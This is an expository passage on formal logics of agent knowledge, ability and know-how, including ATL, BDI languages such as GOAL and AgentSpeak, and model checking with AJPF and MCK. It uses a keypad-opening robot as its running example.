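Most goals take more than one action, so Moore's definition also covers agents that learn what they need along the way. An agent can achieve a goal if it knows of an action that achieves it, or of one after which it will be able to achieve it. To apply this to the robot, the designer has to add runs to the system model in which the robot enters codes in other orders, because the definition now depends on more than what its present program does. Suppose its memory lists the codes it has tried. If 1 and 2 have failed, it knows that entering 3 opens the door. If only 1 has failed, it knows that entering 2 will either open the door or leave it knowing that 3 will. At the start, it knows that entering 1 will either open the door or leave only 2 and 3 to try. So with unlimited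 tries the robot can open the door, even though it does not know the code.

Working backwards from the goal in this way fails when the number of steps has no known limit. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of an agent that wants to cut down a tree. (The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions turn one situation into another.) The agent knows that some finite number of chops will fell the tree, but not how many. It can check after each chop whether the tree is down, so it can clearly fell the tree by chopping until it falls. But while the tree is standing, the agent never knows that one more chop will be enough, so the backward reasoning has no last step to start from. A keypad whose code could be any whole number would pose the same problem.

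To deal with such loops, Lespérance and colleagues judge a way of acting as a whole. An action selection function assigns an action to every situation. An agent can achieve *p* if and only if there is an action selection function σ such that the agent now knows two things:

- following σ will lead to a situation in which the agent knows that *p* is true;
- at every step before then, the agent will know which action σ prescribes.

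For the tree, σ alternates between chopping and checking. The agent always knows which comes next, and in every situation it considers possible, the tree comes down after finitely many steps. Without a way to check, the agent can't fell the tree under the definition, because it would never know that it had succeeded. The keypad robot could succeed without its sensor, because there are only three codes and the door stays open once it has opened. It could enter all three and then know that the door was open.

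The requirement to know the next action rules out plans that are correct but useless. In another of the paper's examples, a treasure lies behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" provably leads to the treasure, but an agent who doesn't know where the treasure is can't carry it out unless it can first look through a window in one of the doors.

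The same paper distinguishes two ways of following instructions that leave a choice open. Suppose an engineer tells the robot to read the code from a label and then "enter some code, so that the door opens". A smart executor looks ahead and picks the code on the label. A dumb executor chooses arbitrarily wherever the instructions allow a choice, so it knows how to carry them out only if every choice would succeed. For example, it could safely follow "keep entering codes you haven't tried until the door opens". An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of executor she has before delegating a task.

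Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve a goal exactly when it smartly knows how to execute the instruction "until you know that the goal holds, do some action", so planning is trivial for a smart executor. This result assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, so a designer who uses the definition to predict success still has to check that the program can find σ.

### Know-how in a world that does not wait

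In the version of the situation calculus that Lespérance and colleagues use, nothing changes unless an agent acts. Singh's definition in *Know-How* allows for other agents and events that affect the outcome while the agent is acting, and it uses trees of actions. A tree consists of an action to perform now and a set of smaller trees. When the action ends, the agent sees what else happened and picks one of the smaller trees. The chapter *Know-How*, which describes the same approach in more detail, gives the example of a sailor who heads straight for the equator and then adjusts his sails to the wind he finds there.

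An agent has know-how for *p* if some tree lets it force *p* to come about on the information it will have. Singh shows that this amounts to the following condition:

An agent knows how to achieve *p* if and only if either it knows that *p* is true, or there is an action *a* such that the agent knows that *a* is available and that, whatever the outcome of *a*, it will then know how to achieve *p*.

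The agent must know that *p* holds at the end, because otherwise it may keep acting, like the robot with the stuck sensor at an open door. The agent doesn't need to store or describe the tree. A program that only reacts to its current input can have know-how, as long as it picks the right action at each step. The longer chapter also defines know-how for agents that follow plans made up of subgoals, and proves that an agent knows how to do the same things under both definitions.

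The chapter uses "raw ability" for ability defined without the knowledge conditions. Someone who can dial every combination of a safe has the raw ability to open it, since the right combination is among them. Singh assumes for simplicity that one wrong combination makes every later attempt fail. A person who doesn't know the combination then has the raw ability to open the safe but not the know-how. The keypad that shuts down after two failures allows a second attempt, but the result is the same.

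Raw ability has the odd consequence that every agent is able to bring about anything that is bound to happen anyway, including the return of Halley's comet. If a guard will unlock the door at six o'clock whatever happens, the robot has the raw ability to get the door open, even with a broken arm. The chapter therefore also defines proper ability, which excludes anything that is already true or inevitable. The drawback is that proper ability is not closed under logical consequence. The robot may be properly able to make it true that the door is open, but not that the door is open or shut.

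Singh's trees have a finite depth, which limits the number of actions. None of them is deep enough for every number of chops that the woodcutter considers possible, so the woodcutter does not know how to fell the tree by Singh's definition, but can fell it by that of Lespérance and colleagues. Singh's limit may be an advantage for an engineer, because most clients would not be satisfied with a robot that is certain to open the door eventually but could take any length of time to do it.

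The chapter recommends stating requirements in terms of know-how. For example, a robot that helps a disabled person should know how to climb the stairs when called. For a particular design, this might mean that its batteries are charged, its load is light and its legs extend far enough, so the designer might make it recharge every hour and carry only small packages. The requirement applies only when someone calls the robot. Singh's stronger notion of reliable know-how requires know-how at every moment in the system model, so a robot whose battery sometimes runs flat away from its charger would not have it.

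### Separating ability from opportunity

Consider a lion in a cage. It is perfectly capable of eating a zebra but never gets the chance. To describe such cases, van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, developed the KARO framework, named after knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Ability covers an agent's internal powers. Opportunity depends on the circumstances, and often consists only of the absence of anything that would interfere. The framework has a separate operator for each:

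- A(α): the agent has the ability to perform action α.
- ⟨do(α)⟩*p*: the agent has the opportunity to perform α, and *p* will be true as a result.

In *An Integrated Modal Approach to Rational Agents*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer combine these with knowledge. It is practically possible for an agent to achieve *p* by α if both A(α) and ⟨do(α)⟩*p* are true. The agent *can* achieve *p* by α if it knows that this is practically possible, and *cannot* if it knows that it is not. An agent may know neither. Suppose the code is 2. It is practically possible for the robot to open the door by entering 2, but at the start the robot does not know this, so neither *can* nor *cannot* applies. If the keypad also has a 7, the robot cannot open the door by entering 7, because it knows that the code is 1, 2 or 3.

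Separating ability, opportunity and knowledge helps a maintainer find out why a robot has failed. If the arm is broken, the robot lacks the ability to press a key. If the keypad has lost power, the robot lacks the opportunity. If both are working, the robot may lack only the knowledge.

Ability is harder to define for sequences of actions. Van Linder and colleagues define an agent as able to perform a sequence if it is able to perform the first action and, after performing it, is able to perform the next. But the caged lion has no opportunity to eat a zebra, so the designer has to stipulate what it could do after eating one. On an optimistic stipulation it could do anything, so it is able to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon. On a pessimistic one it could perform no action at all, so it is unable even to eat a zebra and then do nothing. Van Linder and colleagues find neither result acceptable,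 but they consider the problem minor because practical possibility also requires opportunity, which the lion lacks.

KARO's treatment of tests causes a more serious problem for the keypad robot. One possible plan is "if the code is 1, enter 1; if it is 2, enter 2; otherwise enter 3". KARO counts an agent as able to perform a conditional action if it is able to perform the branch that applies, and it counts every agent as able to confirm any true sentence. This plan is therefore practically possible at all three starting states. The robot knows this, so by definition it can use the plan to open the door at the first try. The plan has the same fault as the unusable plan for finding the treasure. To avoid this, a designer has to restrict the tests in a plan to conditions that the agent can evaluate, such as "if you know that the code is 1".

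Singh identified another difficulty with treating ability as separate from opportunity. To say that an agent has an ability it can't use now is to say that it *would* succeed if it had the opportunity and acted. This brings back a conditional, and evaluating it means imagining a situation that gives the agent the opportunity without creating or destroying the ability. Suppose a robot with a flat battery is in a corridor, and the only charger is beside the locked door. If we imagine the robot at the door, we have to decide whether to imagine it charged as well. Singh avoided the question by defining know-how as ability and opportunity together, in the agent's actual situation. He accepted that this fits everyday language less well.

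### Strategies for agents that see only part of the state

With several agents, success may depend on what the others do. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in 1997 to describe such systems. In its models, every agent chooses an action at each step, and the combination of actions determines the next global state. The basic formula

⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ F *p*

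means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that guarantee that *p* is true sooner or later, whatever the other agents do. With X in place of F, it means that they can guarantee *p* at the next step.

In the original logic, a strategy may depend on the whole global state, including parts the agent can't observe. This is reasonable for chess, where both players see the board. For the robot, the global state includes the code, so a strategy may be to enter 1 when the code is 1, 2 when it is 2 and 3 when it is 3. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ X *the door is open* is therefore true at the start, and it would be true even if the keypad allowed only one try. But no program that reads only the robot's memory and sensor could guarantee that the door opens on the first try.

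The usual fix is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action wherever the agent's local state is the same. Suppose the code is 2 followed by 1 and the robot's memory holds only the latest sensor reading. If its strategy can depend on the global state, the robot can press 2 and then 1. Under a uniform strategy it has to press the same key both times, because the reading is "locked" both times. No uniform strategy therefore opens this door, even one chosen by a designer who knows the code.

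Uniformity alone is not enough, however. On the original keypad with code 2, "always enter 2" is a uniform strategy and it works, but the robot has no reason to choose it over "always enter 1". Two further conditions look similar:

- For every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one, there is a uniform strategy that succeeds from that state.
- There is a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one.

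If only the weaker condition holds, the agent knows that some strategy works but may not know which. Know-how requires the stronger condition, that there is a specific strategy the agent knows will work. If the keypad allows one try, the robot meets only the weaker condition. With unlimited tries it meets both, because it can enter 1 at (locked, 0), 2 at (locked, 1) and 3 at (locked, 2).

This strategy uses only the count, while the stepwise definition needed a memory that listed the codes already tried. If the robot may enter codes in any order, it could reach a count of 2 by entering 1 twice, so it could not infer from the count which code is left. But in the runs that follow this strategy, the robot reaches a count of 2 only after 1 and 2 have both failed. Judging the strategy as a whole takes this into account.

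### The robot under each reading

The table shows how much the answer for one robot depends on the reading, the keypad and the robot's memory. The three codes are equally likely. A fixed rule is a uniform strategy with no random choices.

| Reading of "it can open the door" | Unlimited tries | Shuts down after two failures | Unlimited tries, no count in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some code opens the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
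| The robot knows at the start which code | No | No | No |
| It knows that some uniform strategy works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It knows of one uniform strategy that it works | Yes | No | No |
| Codes for which the best fixed rule succeeds | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Succeeds at least 50 per cent of the time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time | Yes | No | No |

For the keypad that shuts down after two failures, the success rate of two in three depends on the codes being equally likely. If codes 1, 2 and 3 had probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, trying 1 and then 2 would succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the same robot would just meet the 80 per cent threshold.

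A robot that opens two in three doors will not necessarily open any given door on two in three visits. If a door's code is 3 and its keypad resets overnight, a robot that tries 1 and 2 every morning will never open it. A client with only one door may therefore care more about a guarantee than about the average success rate.

Without a count, the robot has the same local state after every failure, so a fixed rule makes it enter the same code every time, even if it has unlimited tries. If it instead chooses a code at random each time, it can try a different code after a failure. With two tries, it succeeds with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. This is better than the fixed rule but worse than a robot with a count. After ten random tries, the chance that the door is open is about 98 per cent. The chance approaches 100 per cent as the tries continue, but no number of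 tries makes success certain.

### What it costs to check

When strategies may depend on the whole global state, checking an ability claim is fast. An algorithm first marks every state in which the goal is true. It then marks every state from which some action is sure to lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. But the model can be huge, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

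With uniform strategies, the algorithm can't treat states one at a time, because choosing an action for one state fixes the action for every other state with the same local state. The robot has three local states in which the door is locked and three codes to choose from in each, which gives 27 fixed rules. Six of them try every code once, so they always open the door. With 20 such local states there would be about 3.5 billion rules. For an agent with no memory beyond its current local state, testing a single rule is easy, but finding one that works is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Wojciech Jamroga and Jürgen Dix proved that checking the full language, in which ability claims can contain other ability claims, is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can repeatedly get instant answers to NP problems.

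An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it has observed, which gives it more strategies but makes its abilities harder to check. For a single agent, an algorithm can track the set of states consistent with the agent's observations. As the robot tries codes in order, its set of possible codes shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3} to {3}. A model with *n* states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such non-empty sets, so the computation can grow exponentially with *n*, although the robot encounters only a few of them.

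When the agents in a team each have perfect recall and see different parts of the state, the question of whether the team has a strategy that guarantees its goal is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every finite model. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a proof in 2011, using a team whose task encodes the operation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each agent has to allow for what its partners may have observed and how they will respond, and there may be no limit to how much of the past matters. Particular systems can still be easy to check. A designer can also give each agent a fixed amount of memory, such as a counter that stops at 2, so that there are only finitely many joint strategies to test. However, a team that fails with a small memory might have succeeded with a larger one.

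## How is a definition tied to code that runs?

A logic of belief can have a clear semantics and sensible axioms without determining what a particular program believes. In the logic, the formula B *the door is open* is true or false at a state of a mathematical model. To apply the formula to a robot, an engineer needs a rule that states which contents of the robot's memory make it true. This rule is called the grounding, and early work on agents often left it out. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, observed that formal theories of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI agents) had developed alongside working systems with little or no connection between the two.

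### Messages whose meaning nobody could test

The gap caused practical problems in standards for messages between programs. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the early 1990s, labels each message with its purpose. A sender uses "tell" to change the receiver's beliefs and "achieve" to change its goals. The FIPA standard, released in 2002, follows KQML closely.

In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin gave these labels a meaning in terms of mental states. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, set out the conditions in that style for a sender S to tell a receiver R that X:

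- S believes X.
- S knows that R wants to know that S believes X.
- R intends to know that S believes X.

Afterwards, R knows that S believes X, and S knows that R knows it.

Suppose the lock on the robot's door has an old controller, and an engineer adds a layer of code that lets it send KQML messages. When a certain bit in the controller is 1, the new layer tells the robot that the door is open. To check whether this message complies with the standard, a tester would have to establish that the controller believes the door is open, and that it knows what the robot wants to know. Even with the complete source code, she may be unable to decide, because no rule connects "believes" with the bit. She can't report a violation either, since the programmer can always choose a reading of "believes" under which the message complied.

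Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1998. Singh proposed defining messages by their social effects instead. For example, a "tell" might publicly commit the sender to the truth of X, which an observer can check without inspecting any agent's memory. Vieira and colleagues consider this approach suitable for general-purpose languages. Designers who want to keep the mental terms have to tie them to running code, and so far they have done this for one programming language, or one family of languages, at a time.

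### Beliefs and goals as data in GOAL

Developers of BDI systems had mostly stored beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Rao attributed this to the difficulty of proving theorems or checking models in the theorists' expressive logics. A natural way to tie those logics' operators to running code is therefore to define them over the data structures.

GOAL, a language that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced, does this in two lines. An agent has a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, both sets of sentences in propositional logic:

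B *p* is true if and only if Σ ⊨ *p*

G *p* is true if and only if *p* ∈ Γ

GOAL defines belief by classical consequence, so every GOAL agent is logically omniscient: it believes everything that follows from its belief base. After two failures, the keypad robot therefore believes that the code is 3. Whenever a rule in the program tests B *p*, the interpreter has to compute whether *p* follows from the belief base, however long that takes.

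The goal base has to meet three conditions. No goal is self-contradictory, the agent doesn't already believe any of its goals, and if a goal logically implies another sentence that the agent doesn't yet believe, that sentence is a goal too. Two separate goals may conflict, because the agent can achieve one after the other. For example, an agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once.

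An agent drops a goal once it believes it has achieved the goal. Otherwise, it does so only if the program contains an explicit "drop" instruction. De Boer and colleagues call this policy blind commitment. Since the policy is part of the language, designers can rely on it in proofs.

Suppose the robot believes that the code is 3 and has two goals, that the door is open and that the light is on. Its program consists of two conditional actions:

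- if B *the code is 3* and G *the door is open*, enter 3;
- if G *the light is on*, switch on the light.

The designer describes the effects of actions by Hoare triples. The triple {φ} *a* {ψ} means that if φ is true before the agent attempts action *a*, then ψ is true afterwards. She supplies two of them, and specifies that entering 3 is always possible:

{B *the code is 3*} enter 3 {B *the door is open*}

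{B *the code is 3*} switch on the light {B *the code is 3*}

She doesn't have to describe what happens to goals, because blind commitment gives a rule for every action except "drop":

{G *p*} *a* {B *p* or G *p*}

Let φ be "the robot believes that the code is 3 and has the goal that the door is open", and let ψ be "the robot believes that the door is open". If φ is true and ψ is not, then after either action at least one of φ and ψ is true, and after entering 3, ψ is true. De Boer and colleagues prove that this is enough to conclude that the robot will eventually believe that the door is open. The proof assumes fair scheduling, meaning that the interpreter keeps giving each action a turn. Otherwise the robot could try the light switch forever. Apart from this assumption, the designer needs only the program text and the triples, and doesn't have to examine the possible histories, whose number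 grows exponentially with the size of the program.

The same method works for a small shopping agent that has to buy two books on the web. If the agent starts on the user's home page with an empty cart and the goal of having bought both books, it will eventually believe that it has bought both. This conclusion is only about the agent's belief base. One of the triples in the proof has the agent believe that it has bought a book once it has paid for the cart, so the proof would still be valid if the shop took the payment and never sent the books.

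In this version of GOAL, an action's effect on the belief base depends only on the action and the previous beliefs. This is a serious restriction for the keypad robot, because what it should believe after entering 1 depends on the sensor, and the language has no step for reading a sensor.

### What "believes" and "intends" mean in AgentSpeak

Rao introduced AgentSpeak in 1996 as a simplified version of PRS, an existing system that reacts to events by choosing among ready-made plans. An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base of simple facts and a library of plans. One plan for the keypad robot could be:

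`+!open(door) : failed(1) & failed(2) <- enter(3)`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of the goal to open the door. The middle part is the context, which must follow from the belief base when the agent chooses the plan. The last part is what the agent then does.

An operational semantics for such a language is a set of rules that define exactly how each step of the interpreter changes the agent's data. In each cycle, the interpreter processes a message, selects an event, finds the plans with a matching trigger, keeps those whose context holds, and adds one of them to the agent's intentions. It then selects an intention and carries out its next step. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans, with the plan for the latest subgoal on top.

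Each mental word now corresponds to something a tester can look up. The robot believes `failed(1)` if its belief base contains a matching fact. It intends to open the door if it has that goal and has chosen a plan for it. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues record the trigger of every plan in progress because these triggers identify the goals that the agent desires and intends.

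This notion of belief is much narrower than GOAL's. The belief base can't contain "the code is 1, 2 or 3", since that is not a simple fact. After two failures the robot will enter 3, but it doesn't believe that the code is 3 unless the programmer wrote a step that adds `code(3)` to the belief base. Without that step, a robot that presses the same keys believes the code is 3 under GOAL's definition but not under this one, and each result is correct under its own language's grounding.

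AgentSpeak also gives "tell" a testable meaning. Each fact in the belief base carries a note of its source, which may be perception, the agent itself or another agent. In the version defined by Vieira and colleagues, if the lock's controller tells the robot that the door is open, the interpreter calls a function that checks whether the robot accepts messages of this kind from this sender. If it does, the interpreter adds `open(door)[controller]` to the belief base. A tester can send the message and inspect the belief base. A programmer can write a plan that requires `open(door)[percept]`, so that the robot carries it out only if it has perceived that the door is open.

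Vieira and colleagues use these rules to prove that two agents can reach a shared belief. Each agent has the same three short plans. The first agent adds the fact to its own belief base, tells the second agent, and asks it to do the same. At the end, each belief base contains the fact twice, once with the agent itself as the source and once with the other agent as the source. The proof assumes that messages arrive, that both agents accept them, and that the agents eventually process every event and intention. It shows only that a shared belief can be reached. To guarantee one in every run, the designer has to make sure that no other plan deletes the fact in the meantime.

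The rules for "tell" describe what the receiver does. The note `[controller]` indicates that the controller believed what it sent, but Vieira and colleagues point out that this is only an indication unless something guarantees that senders are truthful. The old controller is not an AgentSpeak program, so the tester still can't say whether the controller believes the door is open.

### Principles about intention as claims about an interpreter

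In a pure logic, a theorist can adopt a principle about belief and intention as an axiom. Once the logic's operators refer to an interpreter's data, the principle becomes a claim about the interpreter that may be false.

In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira (2004) defined belief, desire and intention in terms of AgentSpeak's operational semantics and worked out which of nine such principles the language satisfies. Rao and Georgeff had formulated all nine based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will succeed.

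For example, suppose the keypad robot has chosen the plan above, so it intends to open the door, and its belief base contains `locked(door)`, `failed(1)` and `failed(2)`. None of these is a prediction that the door will open. The robot therefore intends to open the door without believing that it will open. Bratman's thesis allows this, but Shoham's condition of good faith would have required the belief.

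The other half of the thesis is harder to test. The belief base contains neither negated facts nor facts about the future, so the designer has to decide what would count as believing that the door won't open. If she uses `jammed(door)`, the robot can still store this fact and continue with its intention, because the interpreter doesn't prevent it. She can add `not jammed(door)` to the plan's context, but the interpreter checks the context only when it chooses the plan. If the door jams after that, the robot will still enter the code.

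A program that breaks one of these principles is not necessarily faulty, because theorists have not found one logic that does everything they want. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* compares two well-known candidates. A side-effect problem arises when a logic implies that someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that it will hurt, also intends the pain. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the asymmetry thesis but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved. Rao and Georgeff's logic solves them all but captures only a weak form of the thesis. GOAL avoids the toothache case because an agent's goals include the logical consequences of a goal, but not consequences that also depend on the agent's beliefs.

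### Checking every run of an agent program

Proofs like these take time and expertise. A model checker is a program that searches all of a system's reachable states for a run that violates a given formula. It can show the designer any such run it finds. If it completes the search without finding one, the formula holds in every run.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built AJPF, which checks programs written in several BDI languages. It extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java. Designers can combine ordinary statements about time, such as "eventually" and "always", with operators that AJPF evaluates on the agent's current data:

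- B(*a*, *f*) is true if fact *f* follows from agent *a*'s data, according to the test that the programming language itself uses.
- G(*a*, *f*) is true if *f* is among the agent's goals.
- I(*a*, *f*) is true if *f* is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.

AJPF uses the programming language's own test for belief, so B means the same thing in the check as it does when the program runs. The operators can't be nested, so AJPF can't check what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

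One of the case studies involves two robots, notionally on Mars, and two pieces of rubbish on a grid of five squares by five. One robot searches the grid and carries what it finds to the other, which burns it. The formula required that at some point the first robot intends to continue checking the grid and believes that it is checking it. AJPF confirmed this for every run. Earlier tools had checked the same property on a version of the program in AgentSpeak:

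| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, a general model checker | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, earlier version | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF examined less than a tenth as many states as Spin but took about 500 times as long, because every step from one state to the next involves running many Java instructions. Dennis and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the improvement from 18 hours to 9, since JPF itself had become faster. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they used only a few in their tests with auctions and with a manager handing out tasks.

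To save time, AJPF generally evaluates formulas only at the end of a reasoning cycle. If the robot acquires and loses a belief within one cycle, the check will miss it. The earlier AgentSpeak tools required the designer to set limits in advance on the number of beliefs, pending events and intentions, and verification stopped with an error if the program exceeded one. All these tools also need a simulated environment, and their results hold only for the environment as simulated.

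The last restriction determines what a check can cover if a designer adds a language model to such an agent. For example, the language model might turn messages from the building's tenants into facts such as `permitted(door)`, and the robot's plans might allow it to enter a code only if that fact is in its belief base. The designer can treat the language model as part of the environment and let the checker try every fact the language model might supply. If the check succeeds, the robot never starts entering a code without the stored permission. This guarantee covers the belief base, the plan library and the interpreter, but not the language model, which may supply `permitted(door)` after misreading a message that said nobody was to open the door.

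The designer could also let the language model choose among the applicable plans. The checker then has to verify that a property holds whichever plan the model picks. If the model can write new plans while the robot is running, a check of the original library no longer covers everything the robot may do.

### Checking knowledge on a track

AJPF can't determine whether a robot has information-based knowledge. It evaluates B on one state at a time, whereas the truth of K depends on every possible state in which the robot's local state is the same. Checking K therefore requires a different kind of tool, such as MCK, which Peter Gammie and Ron van der Meyden described in 2004. Such a tool takes a description of the system and of what each agent can observe, and checks formulas that contain K.

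*Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2025) gives an example that MCK can handle. A robot starts at position 0 on a track numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the environment either pushes it one position to the right or leaves it where it is. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most one. The robot's only action is to halt, which we assume is permanent. It should halt once it knows that it is in the goal region, positions 2 to 4.

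The proposed program halts the robot when the sensor reads 3 or more. The table shows the positions where a robot running this program can get each reading.

| Reading | Possible positions | Does the robot know that it is in the goal region? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Yes |

When the reading is 3 or more, every position consistent with it is in the goal region, but when the reading is lower, at least one is outside. So the robot halts exactly when it knows that it has arrived. This can be checked by hand, since there are only 15 possible combinations of position and reading.

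The rows for 4 and 5 depend on the program as well as the sensor. A robot at position 4 gets a reading of 3, 4 or 5 and halts on any of them, so it never reaches position 5, which is outside the goal region. The sensor alone would not rule out position 5 when the reading is 4.

A better memory would not let the robot halt sooner. If it remembered all its readings and none had been above 2, it still could not tell whether it had moved past position 1, because a robot that had never done so could have received exactly the same readings.

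### Compiling a condition into a circuit

In the approaches described so far, the designer writes a program and then checks what it knows or believes. Rosenschein and Kaelbling instead started by specifying a condition that a part of the machine should carry information about, then had a compiler produce that part.

Wooldridge and Jennings describe a compiler for perception called Ruler. The designer states what the machine's inputs mean, which facts always hold, how the world changes, and what an output should mean. The compiler then looks for a circuit whose output has that meaning.

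For the keypad robot, she might ask for a wire that carries a 1 only when the code is 3. The inputs are the sensor reading and the count of failed tries, which is stored in two bits as 00, 01 or 10. She also supplies the facts that the sensor is sound and that the program tries the codes in ascending order. These facts imply that the count reaches 2 only if the code is 3, so the simplest circuit is a wire connected to the left-hand bit of the counter.

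The grounding needs no separate proof, because the compiler selected the wire to fit the condition. But the grounding is only as reliable as the facts the designer supplied, so she has to run the compiler again if a later version of the program tries the codes in a different order.

### Programs that test for knowledge

A knowledge-based program goes further and uses knowledge in its instructions. The one for the robot on the track is:

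- if K *the robot is in the goal region*, halt;
- if not K *the robot is in the goal region*, do nothing.

A computer cannot execute the knowledge-based program directly, because K is not an operation on the contents of memory. An implementation is an ordinary program that uses only the agent's local state and always does what the knowledge-based program prescribes. The table shows that the rule "halt when the reading is at least 3" is an implementation.

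Gammie allows an agent's instructions to test only what that agent knows or doesn't know. Without this restriction, the robot's program could begin "if the robot is in the goal region", a condition the robot can't always evaluate. The robot can always evaluate a condition about its own knowledge, at least in principle, because the answer is the same in all the states it can't tell apart.

Finding an implementation is difficult because the definition is circular. The robot's actions depend on what it knows, what it knows depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on its actions. As a result, a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, exactly one or several.

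For example, a robot stands at a locked door and has no sensor, memory or clock. It can send a signal that unlocks the door permanently. Its local state never changes, so an ordinary program without random choices can only make it send the signal at every step or never send it.

| Instruction | If it never signals | If it always signals | Implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal if you know that the door is locked | The door stays locked and the robot knows it, so it should signal | The door is locked at first and unlocked later, so the robot never knows that it is locked and should not signal | None |
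| Signal unless you know that the door is locked | The robot knows that the door is locked, so it should not signal | The robot never knows that the door is locked, so it should signal | Two |

Running each program creates conditions that make it wrong under the first instruction and right under the second, so the second instruction doesn't determine whether the door will ever open.

Giving the robot a clock solves both problems, because each instruction then has exactly one implementation. The door is locked at step 0 in every run, so a robot that can tell which step it is at knows at step 0 that the door is locked. Under the first instruction, it signals at once, and from step 1 onwards it knows that the door is unlocked and stops. Under the second, it never signals.

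Gammie's general result has the same basis. He requires agents to be able to tell the time, so that they never confuse states from different steps, and he allows tests only about the present. What an agent knows at a given step then depends only on what could have happened up to that step, which earlier instructions have already determined. One can therefore work out the possible runs step by step, without circularity, and the implementation is essentially unique. Tests about the future would reintroduce circularity. For example, no program can implement "signal if you know that the door will never be unlocked", even with a clock.

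Gammie also gives an algorithm that constructs implementations, with a correctness proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. He ran the algorithm on the robot on the track and the muddy children puzzle, in which children use what the others say they know to work out whether their own foreheads are muddy.

The robot on the track needs the clock too. If its local state contains only the current reading, "halt when the reading is exactly 3" is a second implementation. Under this program, the robot can pass through position 4 with a reading of 4 or 5 and go on to position 5. Because the sensor can also read 4 at position 5, a robot with that reading doesn't know that it is in the goal region and is right not to halt. It may travel along the track forever while following its instructions. With a clock, this program is no longer an implementation. At step 4 the robot can't have moved beyond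 position 4, so if the sensor then reads 4, the robot knows that it is in the goal region and has to halt.

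## What do these ascriptions tell us about what the agent will do?

Suppose three keypad robots differ only in their programs. Each has an arm, a sensor and a memory that records the latest reading and the codes already tried. One robot enters the codes in ascending order until its sensor reads "open", another does the same in descending order, and the third waits. The keypads allow any number of tries.

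| Program | Code is 1 | Code is 2 | Code is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Opens at first try | Opens at second try | Opens at third try |
| Descending | Opens at third try | Opens at second try | Opens at first try |
| Waiting | Never opens | Never opens | Never opens |

In a system model with runs for every order of entries, all three robots start with the same knowledge, namely that the door is locked and the code is 1, 2 or 3. They also all have the know-how to open it, because each could enter the codes in turn. So a complete account of what each robot knows and can do at the start would be the same, even though one of them will never touch the keypad.

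Ascriptions of ability rule some things out. For example, nobody should rely on any of the three robots to open a door whose keypad allows only one try. But to predict what a robot will do, an engineer also needs to know how it chooses among its abilities.

### Intention as a choice of futures

Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, added intention to knowledge and know-how for this reason. In his models, the future branches. A scenario is one complete way things could go from a given moment, and at each moment one scenario is the real one, the way things will in fact go. The model also assigns to each agent, at each moment, a set of scenarios that it prefers. Then:

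An agent intends *p* if and only if *p* comes about sooner or later on every scenario that the agent prefers.

Suppose a household robot prefers two scenarios. The room becomes warm in both, but only one has a breeze. The robot intends to warm the room and does not intend to create a breeze.

Singh requires every agent to prefer at least one scenario, since an agent that preferred none would trivially intend everything. So whatever an agent intends happens in some possible future. But intending something doesn't imply knowing how to achieve it, or vice versa.

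In Singh's example, a designer would normally require a cash machine to pay out if a customer inserts a valid card and the machine holds enough money. This requirement doesn't distinguish whether the machine intends to pay from whether it can. After accepting a card, the machine may intend to pay any amount below some limit but be unable to because it has run out of notes or its rollers have jammed. If it can tell how much the customer wants, it can offer a smaller sum instead. By Singh's definition, an empty machine can intend to pay only if it does pay in some possible future, for example after somebody refills it. It still lacks the know-how to pay, because it can't make anybody refill it.

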